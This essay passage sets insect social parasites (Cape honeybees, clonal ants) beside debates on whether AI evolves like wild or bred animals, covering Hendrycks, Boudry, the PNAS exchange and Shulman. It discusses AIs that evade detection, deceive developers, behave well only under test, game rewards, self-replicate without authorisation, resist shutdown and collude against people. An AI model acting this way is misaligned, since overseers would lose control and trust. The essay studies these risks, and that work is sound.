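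All these parasites appear to descend from one worker. A single bee carries at most two versions of any gene, whereas a large group of unrelated bees carries many. Geneticists found no more than two versions of each DNA marker among parasites from a wide area of north-eastern South Africa, apart from a few mutations. The parasites differ slightly from one another because paired chromosomes swap segments as an egg forms.

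A takeover lasts about nine weeks on average but can last four months. The host workers forage less, and fights break out at the entrance and inside the hive. The host workers feed the brood from the parasites' eggs better than their own. At some point the host queen disappears, though Neumann and Hepburn say nobody knows how. The new Cape bees mostly lay eggs and do little foraging or nursing. Without a queen to replace the host workers, the colony runs out of labour and dies.

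Host workers are not related to the parasites' offspring, so they would gain by destroying the eggs, but they fail to do so. Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002), in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, found that the parasites develop active ovaries even though the host colony has a queen, and that their eggs escape the removal that worker-laid eggs normally face. They call this a case of a society "unable to control the selfish actions of its members". Chemical mimicry probably keeps the hosts from recognising what they should remove. According to *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*, Cape workers imitate the secretions of several of a queen's glands, and host workers treat them as queens.

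### Anarchistic honeybees

A few lineages of ordinary honeybees use a similar disguise. Biologists call them anarchistic because their workers lay eggs in colonies that have a queen. These workers produce a queen pheromone in larger amounts than other workers do, and their eggs carry high levels of the compounds that mark a queen's eggs.

Anarchistic bees have remained rare, probably in part because they produce sons. A son has to mate with a queen to pass on his genes, and his daughters get half of their genes from her, so any combination of genes that helped a worker cheat is likely to break up within a few generations. A Cape worker passes the whole combination to her daughters, who can immediately invade another colony. Another difference is that African honeybee colonies seem unusually poor at resisting Cape workers.

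The disguise might be harder to evolve in other species. In the common wasp, one hormone appears to control both a female's fertility and the chemicals that mark her eggs. A worker whose eggs smelled like a queen's would probably smell fertile herself, and her nestmates could react to that, though selection might eventually separate the two traits.

### Why near-identical ants police each other

The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, has no queens, and every worker can lay eggs that grow into copies of her. In *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant*, Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues (2013) report an average relatedness of 0.99 within a colony. Yet they regularly saw ants drag a nestmate out of the nest, pin her down by the legs, and bite and sting her for hours or days, and most victims died.

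These ants follow a strict schedule. For about 18 days they stay in the nest and lay eggs. The eggs then hatch together, and for the next 16 days the adults stop laying and raid other ants' nests to feed the larvae. The larvae synchronize the adults. When Teseo and colleagues removed the larvae, the adults' ovaries became active, and when they put larvae back, the ovaries shut down. *Offspring chemical control of adult reproductive transitions in a social insect* has since identified a compound that only larvae produce and that stops adults from laying.

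Teseo and colleagues watched 11 colonies for 13 months and dissected 201 victims. Over 92% of the victims had four to six ovarioles, the tubes in which eggs form, compared with only about 5% of ants in a normal colony. About 93% of the attackers had two. About 85% of the attacks happened while the colony was raising larvae, when the victims' ovaries were as active as those of ants in the laying phase. The victims were therefore highly fertile ants that had not responded to the larvae. Equally fertile ants that followed the colony's cycle were mostly left alone. A follow-up study, *Dysfunctional reproductive physiology, and not reproductive activation, triggers policing in experimental colonies* (2013), also concluded that active ovaries alone do not provoke an attack.

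Relatedness cannot explain these killings. In eight colonies the victims, their attackers and other ants were genetically identical at every marker tested. Two more colonies contained two slightly different genotypes, but neither was more common among the victims.

A short calculation shows why policing can still pay. Suppose that an ant that ignores the timetable would have v more offspring if she lived, that her behaviour would cost the rest of the colony D offspring, and that killing her takes effort worth e offspring. In a clone, all these offspring carry the same genes, so it makes no difference whose they are. Selection favours killing her if

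D > v + e

When colony members are highly related, they have no reason to compete over whose young the colony rears, but they still have a reason to stop any individual that lowers the total number reared. By the same reasoning, AI copies with identical weights could gain from shutting down a faulty copy that harms their fleet. They would gain nothing from stopping a copy that harms only people, unless people penalized the fleet for that harm.

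Teseo and colleagues did not measure D. They argue that an ant without a timetable could lay again within five to nine days, so colonies of such ants should produce more young and take over. Biologists don't find such colonies in nature, so Teseo and colleagues conclude that losing the timetable must harm a colony more than the extra young help it. This is plausible, but it infers the harm from the colonies' absence instead of observing it directly.

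Cape honeybees are a second example. Teseo and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks, which found that Cape workers police one another's eggs in their own colonies even though relatedness does not favor it. Such cases should be interpreted cautiously. Researchers first thought that another clonal ant, *Platythyrea punctata*, policed identical individuals, but later found that its colonies often merge and that the ants police more when their colony is more mixed.

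### How selfish variants arise among clones

*A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites* (Trible, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) describes a selfish variant of the clonal raider ant, discovered within a few generations of its origin. Some pupae in a laboratory colony had wings, which nobody had reported in females of this species. The adults had other features of a queen, though they were barely larger than workers. Trible and colleagues swapped eggs between the two types to test whether upbringing caused the difference. Eggs from the winged ants always grew into winged ants, even when ordinary workers raised them, and ordinary eggs always grew into ordinary ants.

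Trible and colleagues then compared the genomes of two winged ants with those of 15 ordinary ones. The two types differed consistently at only 400 of about 169,000 variable sites, and 91% of these differences were on one chromosome. Ordinary ants have two different versions of a long stretch of that chromosome, while winged ants have two copies of the same version. The way these ants clone themselves can cause this, because chromosomes still swap segments as the egg forms, and a daughter sometimes inherits two copies of the same version of a segment. The winged form therefore probably arose from a single copying accident that added no new genetic information, though they cannot rule out that one of 28 smaller mutations elsewhere in the genome caused it instead.

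The winged ants laid 0.43 eggs a day, compared with 0.19 for ordinary ants. They also worked less. In colonies with equal numbers of both types, winged scouts started an average of 1.5 food raids and ordinary scouts 6.75. But winged larvae survived less well in competition with ordinary ones, and winged ants often died while emerging from the pupal skin. All of them emerged safely when they made up a tenth of the pupae or less, but only about half did when they were the majority. Where winged ants were a minority, these gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and their share of the young was about the same as their share of the colony. The experiments show that winged ants can live off ordinary workers, but not that they would spread.

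Policing one kind of cheating can leave another kind unchecked. Trible and colleagues saw no attacks on the winged ants, although this species kills nestmates that lay eggs at the wrong time. Teseo and colleagues had predicted something similar. They argued that an ant that lays eggs among larvae is easy to detect, so a true cheat would do better to lay more than her share during the laying phase.

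The winged ants also reveal a weakness in the genetic evidence on policing. They matched ordinary ants at the few DNA markers researchers normally use to tell clones apart, and only whole-genome sequencing revealed the difference. Teseo and colleagues used six to eight such markers, so they could have missed a mutation that made some of the attacked ants misbehave. They acknowledge this possibility but think new mutations are too rare to explain most cases, since they estimate that nestmates attack between 0.09% and 0.9% of all individuals. More likely, the attacked ants have the same genes as their nestmates but express them differently, much as AI copies with identical weights can behave differently.

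In the Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, selfish variants occur in the wild. The species has no queens, and females lay eggs while they are young and work when they are older. Some colonies also contain larger ants that have more ovarioles and do little except lay eggs. These could be specialists with the same genes as their nestmates, in which case their eggs would pass on their nestmates' genes too, or they could be a separate lineage living at the others' expense.

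Researchers typed ants at four genetic markers and found 30 genotypes. All the ants with one of these genotypes were large, and the same pattern held in samples from 2001, 2005 and 2008. The large ants were more closely related to the workers around them than those workers were to workers from another population, so the cheats had evolved from cooperative ants of their own species. Size alone does not identify a cheat, because some normal genotypes also seem to produce large ants, presumably when food is plentiful.

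Biologists disagree about how many genetic changes turned Cape workers into parasites. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* links parasitism to several, while a 2019 paper cited by Neumann and Pirk attributes it to a change in a single letter of DNA. Either way, the lineage in the north needed only one founder.

### How they move between colonies

A selfish lineage that stays in one colony can do only limited damage. Honeybees often enter the wrong hive, and where hives stand close together, up to 40% of a colony's workers may come from other colonies, according to *Rebel honeybee workers have a tendency to become intraspecific reproductive parasites*. Cape workers also seem to seek out distant colonies. Neumann and Hepburn describe an experiment in which researchers marked 12,034 workers from Cape, African and hybrid colonies. Ten days later, the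 researchers found 579 in another hive at the same site and 89 at a different site.

The longer journeys did not look like navigational errors. Hybrids entered neighbouring hives most often but rarely went further. Cape workers travelled to other sites more often than the other two groups combined, and more than 80% of these Cape travellers came from a single colony. If the tendency to travel is inherited, selection could increase it.

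Parasites can also travel with whole groups of bees. When a colony abandons its nest or divides, Cape workers may join the swarm, which sometimes merges with another colony. Beekeepers have moved the parasites furthest, by driving hives across the country.

Colonies do defend themselves. Neumann and Pirk put newly emerged workers of three kinds into four African honeybee colonies, tracked them for ten days, then removed the survivors and repeated the test with new workers. The average daily losses were as follows:

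| Introduced workers | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic Cape lineage | 19.7% | 39.4% |
| Other Cape bees | 16.8% | 31.4% |
| Unrelated African honeybees | 13.8% | 21.3% |

The African honeybees posed no threat of takeover, so their losses give a rough measure of false alarms. The gap between their losses and the parasitic lineage's grew from 6 to 18 percentage points, so the hosts had become better at telling the two apart as well as more hostile in general. A Cape worker needs about six and a half days to become reproductively active. If the daily loss rate were constant, about 24% of the parasites would survive that long in the first test and 4% in the second. Four small observation hives cannot show how well full-sized colonies defend themselves, and the continuing losses in South Africa suggest that many do so poorly.

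*Pristomyrmex* cheats have no special way of getting into a colony. In the experiments reported in *Colony introduction assays to study nestmate discrimination of the ant Pristomyrmex punctatus*, host workers attacked them as they would any stranger, and only 6.7% got in. Hosts therefore keep most cheats out by recognising them as outsiders, even though they cannot recognise selfishness itself. This gives no protection against a variant that arises inside the colony, as the winged raider ants did.

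Such recognition can also weaken. Clonal raider ants normally discriminate against foreign clones, but Rockefeller University's *How ants distinguish friend from foe* describes experiments in which adults changed which ants they recognized as colony members. The ants still innately recognized their own genotype, so learning did not fully erase the distinction.

### Why killing the host does not always end them

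A lineage that destroys its colony can survive if some of its members leave in time. Let N be the number of intruders that an infested colony sends out before it dies, and p the probability that any one of them establishes itself in a new colony. While uninfested colonies are plentiful, the lineage spreads if

Np > 1

In the laboratory, 6.7% of *Pristomyrmex* cheats succeeded in intruding into other colonies. At that rate, an infested colony has to send out about 15 intruders for the cheat lineage to persist, so even a defence that turns away 93% of intruders may be too weak.

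Competition between fleets of AI agents, even fleets that each start from a single copy, can therefore protect caring dispositions only if selfish copies disappear when their fleet fails. Selfish copies can outlast the fleet they ruined if they move to another company's servers or if users take the copies' instructions elsewhere.

Under this condition, if the host lives half as long, twice as many intruders must leave each week to keep N the same. Neumann and Hepburn report that the Cape lineage damages its hosts more than Cape workers from the coastal city of Port Elizabeth do, yet spreads less efficiently, because its members behave more like queens and tend to stay on the comb. They suggest that competition between parasite strains produced this combination. Inside a shared host, the strain that reproduces fastest gets most of the food, even if the host dies sooner as a result. The lineage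 has nevertheless lasted for decades, with beekeepers' crowded and mobile hives making up for its poor dispersal.

*Pristomyrmex* cheats do less damage. Field observations show that the other ants in a colony reproduce less as the proportion of cheats rises. Selection within colonies therefore favours the cheats, while selection between colonies favours colonies without them. Theory predicts that a cheating lineage will soon die out under these conditions, but researchers have found the same lineage in several colonies whose other members had different genotypes, so it evidently moves between colonies. *Persistence of the single lineage of transmissible 'social cancer'* estimates that it has lasted between 200 and 9,200 generations, which is too long for a brief outbreak even at the lower figure.

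Selfish lineages do not always persist. In laboratory populations of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, some cheating strains drove the population to extinction, some died out while the cooperators survived, and others coexisted with the cooperators.

A parasitic lineage can also become a separate species. According to Trible and colleagues, worker-sized queens have replaced the workers in more than a dozen ant lineages, and every known ant species without workers lives inside the colonies of other ants. Simms, in *every ant is a queen in this parasitic species*, reports that one recently described parasite has no males either. Its queens clone themselves and take over the colonies of other ants to have their young reared. Workerless parasites typically remain rare among their hosts, which leaves enough healthy colonies for the next generation to invade.

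## The dispute over whether AI systems evolve like wild animals or like bred ones

People usually decide which AI systems stay in use, whereas nobody decides which Cape honeybee workers reproduce. A company releases one version and retires another, or a user keeps the assistant that works best. AI researchers, philosophers and biologists disagree about whether this human choice is enough to stop selection from producing selfish AI.

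### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Some developers may succeed in building altruistic AIs, but he argues that others will build less altruistic AIs that outcompete the altruistic ones.

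Hendrycks supports the claim about AI development with three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. A population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, if later members resemble earlier ones, and if some variants spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three, because companies adapt models to different jobs, build new models from old ones, and drop the ones that sell badly. Resemblance doesn't require exact copying, so a model trained from scratch still counts as a descendant if its developers reuse an earlier model's design and data.

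The claim about selfishness is harder to establish. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some profitable illegal ones, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects agents to spread for similar reasons if they seem more useful than they are or are inconvenient to switch off.

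He uses the word "selfish" broadly. An AI is selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever its goals, so software that puts a worker out of a job can qualify. So can an AI that is generous to other AIs but not to people. The broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfish AI, but it weakens the conclusion, because much of the behaviour it covers is ordinary commercial success, which is very different from seizing power.

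People currently do most of the selecting, but Hendrycks argues in an appendix that developers have less choice than they appear to. They release the model that keeps them competitive, and a developer who prefers a gentler but less capable model loses customers to one who doesn't. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection, with people carrying it out.

He also points to the field's history. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers later adopted systems that learned for themselves and performed far better, even though nobody fully understood them. This is good evidence that developers will trade transparency for performance, but weak evidence of selection for selfishness, since an opaque model can still be helpful.

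### Cooperation that leaves people out

Animals have evolved to help each other in several ways, and Hendrycks considers whether any of these would lead AIs to help people. One is reciprocity, in which an individual helps others that may return the favour or think better of it for helping. This works while people have something to offer, but once AIs are far more capable than any person, our help and good opinion may be worth little to them. Hendrycks compares this with how we treat ravens. We rarely cooperate with them because they have little to give us. AIs would still have plenty to offer each other, so they could keep helping each other and leave people out.

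Kinship has the same effect, since AI copies can be closely related to each other but not to people. Hendrycks makes two mistakes in arguing this, though neither changes the result. He states Hamilton's rule backwards, saying the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness when it must be smaller. He also says people are more closely related to cows than to AIs, which confuses relatedness with overall genetic similarity.

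Group selection could favour mixed groups of AIs and people, but only if mixed groups do better than groups of AIs alone. Group selection also tends to make groups hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop but attack other troops. AIs would be more likely to see each other as members of their group than to see people as members. A group of AIs without people could not yet operate for long, but Hendrycks's argument concerns a time when it could.

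AIs might also reason their way to morality. Hendrycks answers that this would protect people only if reasoning can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AIs act on them. An AI that became a convinced utilitarian, for example, might replace people with digital minds that get more happiness from the same resources.

### Hendrycks's countermeasures

Hendrycks proposes several layers of protection and expects each to have holes. Developers can reward good behaviour in training, but AIs often find loopholes. In one boat-racing game, an AI earned a high score by circling three targets and never finished the race. Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament" to avoid committing an AI to a single flawed goal. The AI simulates delegates for different moral theories, with each theory's number of delegates proportional to how likely it is to be true, and acts on the bargain they reach.

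Rewards and punishments can also leave harmful dispositions in place. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people can behave well when they might get caught. An AI that recognises a test could likewise survive selection by behaving well during it. Hendrycks therefore also wants safeguards inside the AI, including an artificial conscience, which is a separate module that blocks immoral actions much like the veto in Balogh's networks, and automated inspection of a network's internal workings for harmful plans.

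To deal with AIs that slip through, Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and people that restrains any AI trying to dominate the rest. Hinton similarly hopes that AI mothers would control a rogue AI. The coalition would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and the result would be disastrous if its members colluded against people. To guard against collusion, Hendrycks would keep the coalition dependent on people, for example by designing AIs that need human wellbeing to function. But he expects selection to eventually favor AIs that get around this dependence.

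He also asks governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation and to avoid giving AIs rights for several decades, since rights would limit people's power to decide which AIs spread. Lastly, he urges companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to end the competition between them. This would address the cause of the problem, because a developer who no longer fears losing to a rival can release a caring AI even if it performs slightly worse.

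### The domestication argument

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are too weak to predict selfishness. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so both dog breeding and the evolution of wolves meet them. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses these minimal conditions to show that AIs will evolve, then draws conclusions that follow only if selection is blind, meaning that nobody is choosing.

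To separate the two cases they use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who describes evolving populations as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how faithful copying is, whether small changes in a trait bring small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features as opposed to luck. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with typical natural selection on the following points, among others:

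| | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Copying errors, deliberate redesign or both |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from rival and older lineages |
| What does the selecting | The natural environment | Developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich consider the source of selection the most important difference. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. In Boudry and Friederich's view, AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and retire. Dog breeders have produced meek and obedient animals by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding, and AI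 developers can treat deceitful or domineering systems the same way.

Domestication does not guarantee safety. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AIs to be lethal while keeping full control of their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for resources over many generations. Selection would probably make such AIs selfish and eager to dominate, and they would resist attempts to switch them off.

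Whether care for people survives therefore depends on who controls copying and whether they benefit from copying AIs that care. The domestication argument is strongest on the question of control. To address whether those in control benefit, Boudry and Friederich rely on the history of other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because a reputation for carelessness drives passengers away. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation.

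The comparison with aviation is imperfect. Passengers who choose a careless airline risk their own lives, so they have an interest in safety, but a company that chooses an AI agent because it negotiates ruthlessly may profit from harm to somebody else. Boudry and Friederich recognise that regulation and liability law can make the company pay for that harm, but human control over copying would not protect people without such laws.

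That control is also becoming less complete. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild, as Boudry and Friederich could point out, but AI systems already play a substantial and growing part in designing their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) starts from this observation. In its model, people decide which programs receive computing resources, while the programs, unlike bred dogs, design their own descendants. In terms of the Price equation, people control the selection term and AIs control much of the transmission term.

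Boudry and Friederich consider AIs that direct their own evolution, and argue that this would not be blind selection either. They are right, but an AI with foresight could still choose successors that care less about people.

Boudry and Friederich make a better point about deception. An AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so the hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. But if mutation occasionally produces a selfish copy in a large population, for any reason, concealment only has to explain how that copy's lineage survives the breeders' selection. Boudry and Friederich add that selection would be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without provoking an effective response from developers, and they see no compelling reason to expect this.

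### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

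The distinction between wild and bred AI systems is almost the same as the one between feral and domesticated AI. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. For example, parasites evolved in Tierra, a digital world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and then parasites of those parasites evolved too. An organism also doesn't need superior intelligence to manipulate another, as the rabies virus shows.

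Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control lowers the risk, but they doubt it will last. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk or coat colour, which don't affect how easily people can control them. AI developers instead select for cognitive ability, which could also help an AI deceive people or escape. Imperfect control is also dangerous because it favours AIs that evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They therefore want people to keep central and complete control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

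They also draw different lessons from borrowing between lineages. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens when developers share improvements widely, because lineages then mix. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that bacteria become resistant quickly by taking up genes that evolved in other lineages, and that an AI could similarly find and incorporate code that helped it replicate. Borrowing makes AI less like a typical case of natural selection, but it could also spread a selfish trait faster.

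Boudry responded with a letter to PNAS titled "Domesticated, not feral". A longer version of the argument, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues regard as a step towards an ecosystem. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests, so people still decide what succeeds.

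He also argues that AI doesn't become harder to control as it becomes more capable, because chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while an agent that writes code and operates other computers is learning skills it would need to escape, whether or not it ever has a reason to use them.

Much of the disagreement is about AI models that anyone can download. Müller and colleagues say that so many users copy and modify these models that the process looks more like evolution in the wild than breeding. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, even if there are many breeders. Many medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan, and a single selfish type is less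 likely to take over when breeders want different things. If a platform breeds an addictive AI, the harm comes from the platform's desire for profit, as it does when companies sell cigarettes.

Boudry is right that this selection isn't blind. But if platforms prefer engaging copies to caring ones, care can disappear as fast as it would in the wild. The different tastes of Boudry's farmers would help only if some of them wanted care. Partial control can even help a lineage that nobody wants. South African beekeepers, for example, helped parasitic Cape honeybees spread by moving hives that contained them.

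Boudry thinks AIs will probably go feral at some point, by accident or through malice, and would be hard to stamp out. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AIs hunting down feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is only modestly reassuring, since African honeybees have survived as a subspecies while losing thousands of colonies a year to parasites. A commenter on Boudry's essay added that feral dogs are still far friendlier than wolves because they keep traits that people bred into them. Escaped AIs might likewise stay docile at first, but if docility reduced their copying, they could lose it within a few hundred rounds of copying, which might not take long for software.

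### Rare failures

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even under full human control. As AI systems become more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their behaviour alone, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures.

Even developers who control the copying of a model and want it to be safe cannot select against a failure they have never seen. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one task out of a million, and its developers test it on 10,000 tasks. There is a 99% chance that they see nothing wrong. If they then release the model and its copies perform a million tasks a day, they can expect about one disaster a day.

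Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders have nearly always worked without understanding the mechanism. They successfully bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But breeding also sometimes failed, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous. Those failures were local, whereas a developer can deploy millions of copies of a faulty model before the fault appears.

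Müller and colleagues also cite two experiments as evidence that the threat is close. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting. In the other, they made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they attacked. Müller and colleagues say that this ability did not evolve but could make an ecosystem scenario possible. When an AI copies itself, people no longer decide whether it is copied, so these results count directly against the claim that AI is fully domesticated. They don't show that any lineage of self-copying AIs has persisted outside a laboratory or become more selfish.

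The two sides still disagree most about deception. Müller and colleagues say that it already emerges from training and could give AIs leverage over people. Boudry answers that a language model only imitates deception found in human writing. A moth's deceptive wing markings help its genes spread, but a released model's future copying does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

That last claim seems too strong. If an assistant exaggerates its success and its users therefore keep it, recommend it or copy its instructions, the exaggeration has helped it to spread. Boudry makes a stronger point when he says that AI companies retrain models that deceive, which puts deceptive models at a disadvantage. But companies can retrain only against the deception they notice. He reasonably asks for evidence that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on, which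 Müller and colleagues do not provide in their reply.

They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious harm. Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm, citing the opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Both sides nevertheless support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

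### Measuring evolvability

A regulator would need to know when a system has moved from a breeder scenario towards an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five properties in a further letter to PNAS:

- whether the system can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next
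- whether it can vary these, for example by rewriting its instructions
- what selection pressures act on it, such as benchmarks, sales or the need to avoid detection
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computing or robots

They consider the assessment urgent because some agents already revise their own prompts, skills and memory while running continuously. Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records of these parts as well as of the model, and could release an agent only if it met conditions such as being unable to acquire cloud computing by itself and passing shutdown tests in unfamiliar circumstances.

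Despite the title, Rana and Singh give no numerical thresholds. Their lineage records could supply some of the missing numbers if operators also tested copies for care. Operators could then measure how often a caring copy produces an uncaring one and which type multiplies faster, which are the two terms of the Price equation. The proposed conditions mostly concern control over copying, so a company could meet all of them, keep perfect records and still breed care out of its agents because uncaring ones sold better.

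### Can competition preserve good values?

Hendrycks fears that unrestrained competition would eventually eliminate every value except successful reproduction. The AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned this in a talk at a San Diego workshop in December 2025. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean with few separate habitats, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is that an organism with limited energy can't be best at everything. Another is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type loses its advantage as it becomes common, because other species evolve to exploit or resist it.

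This matters for the earlier calculations, which assumed that caring copies have the same disadvantage however rare they become. Suppose instead that a fifth of all demand comes from customers who accept only caring AIs, that selfish AIs serve the rest, and that copies multiply in proportion to the demand they meet. Even if caring copies leave 5% fewer successors than selfish ones with the same number of customers, their share settles at about 19%. Below that level, each caring copy has enough extra customers to offset its disadvantage. Caring copies would then persist indefinitely, provided those customers could tell which AIs really cared.

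Millidge goes further and argues that competition produced human kindness. Groups that cooperate outcompete individuals that don't, so selection favours affection, friendship and anger at cheats. He thinks AIs under similar pressures might develop values we would recognise. They might even cooperate better than we do, because they could exchange thoughts directly, remember past behaviour for longer and inspect each other's internal workings.

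His argument requires the agents to have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They must also gain from working together, remember how others have behaved and be able to punish cheats. And they must lack the computing power to work out in every case whether cheating would benefit them. General rules such as "don't steal" are useful shortcuts for agents that can't do this calculation, and an agent that could do it might not need values at all.

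Many AIs might meet these conditions with one another. They would then largely choose their own partners, and they would have reason to prefer partners that are honest and useful to them. People would benefit only if they were worth having as partners, and they would not meet the condition of roughly equal power if AIs became far more capable. Millidge therefore gives a good reason to expect cooperation among AIs, but Hendrycks expected that too, and his point about the ravens still holds.

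Millidge says he has no good answers about what position people will have. He suggests giving as many AIs as possible values that overlap with ours, so that they have reason to band together against one that would harm us. He also hopes brain–computer interfaces will let people take part in AI society directly. He expects some copies inside any large cooperative system to start reproducing for themselves, as cancer cells do in a body, and compares alignment to the body's defences against them.

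## Populations restored from one saved original

A cancer cell multiplies faster than its neighbours, but its descendants normally die with the patient, because children grow only from eggs and sperm. An AI operator could organise a population of copies in a similar way, by keeping one saved original, making every working copy from it and deleting each copy before it has changed much. A copy that turned selfish could still do harm while it ran, but no later copy would descend from it.

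Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described groups of emulated human minds restored from one saved original. He argued that these groups would outcompete more loosely organised ones. If he is right, an operator could use this method for AI copies without becoming less competitive.

### Why emulated minds might accept deletion

A whole brain emulation is a program that mimics a human brain closely enough to behave as the person would. Shulman cites a technical roadmap suggesting that such programs might be feasible by the middle of this century. An emulation could do almost any mental work that people can, and its owner could copy it as easily as any other software.

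People work much better when they are rested and interested than they do on average. An owner could therefore save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold for tasks under an hour. Owners could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Emulations that wanted to go on living would resist both practices, but in what Shulman calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations, each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims.

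He gives several reasons why an emulated person might agree to this. Some people think what matters in survival is the continuation of their memories and character, in whatever body. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. If the person does survive, being deleted and replaced by a copy saved last night may be no worse than forgetting an evening. Other people care more about a cause than about their own survival, as some soldiers do. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want them to care about each other, since it would care about all of them equally.

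Saved states would also keep the group's values stable. Testers could put copies of one saved state through staged situations, and inspect the software directly, until they knew its loyalties. Every later copy would start with the same loyalties. Experience might change those loyalties, so the group would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work.

Shulman expects market competition to spread such groups. Owners would keep making copies until an emulation's wages barely covered the cost of its computing power. A lineage with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for computers, and emulations that refused deletion could no longer afford to run. A country could ban the practice, but if economies doubled every few weeks, it might soon fall far behind a country that allowed it.

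The economist Robin Hanson disputed much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*. If every copy comes from one version, the group loses much of what its members learn, because there may be no easy way to merge skills that separate copies acquired. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also thinks ordinary contracts could provide most of the gains. For example, an emulation could agree, before its owner created it, that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Successful organisations often enforce shared values in small groups, but they do this much less on the scale of a nation.

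Hanson makes a good case that superorganisms need not grow to the size of a civilisation. That limit matters less to an operator who only wants to preserve caring dispositions in one fleet. Contracts are a poor substitute for a superorganism here, because they let copies' values diverge and protect people only while people can enforce them.

### What carries over to AI models

The technical steps carry over easily to AI models. Developers can save a model's weights, test them and start any number of copies from them. Running copies of a language model normally all load the same fixed weights. Testing may even work better than it does on a single long-lived mind, because a fresh copy doesn't remember earlier tests and testers can repeat a staged situation as often as they like. If a model does something disastrous in one task out of a million, testers who run five million realistic trials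 have less than a 1% chance of never seeing it, provided the model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work.

Other steps depend on human psychology. The gain from saving a worker at its best moment is large because people get tired and bored. Hanson's objection that more loyalty would weaken other traits, such as mental agility, also concerns human minds, which evolution has already adapted to working in loyal teams. The philosophical reasons for accepting deletion may be irrelevant to an AI model that has no wish to continue. But Hinton expects capable agents to acquire the goal of staying alive. If an operator's copies had that goal, the operator would need enough control over the computers to delete the copies without their consent.

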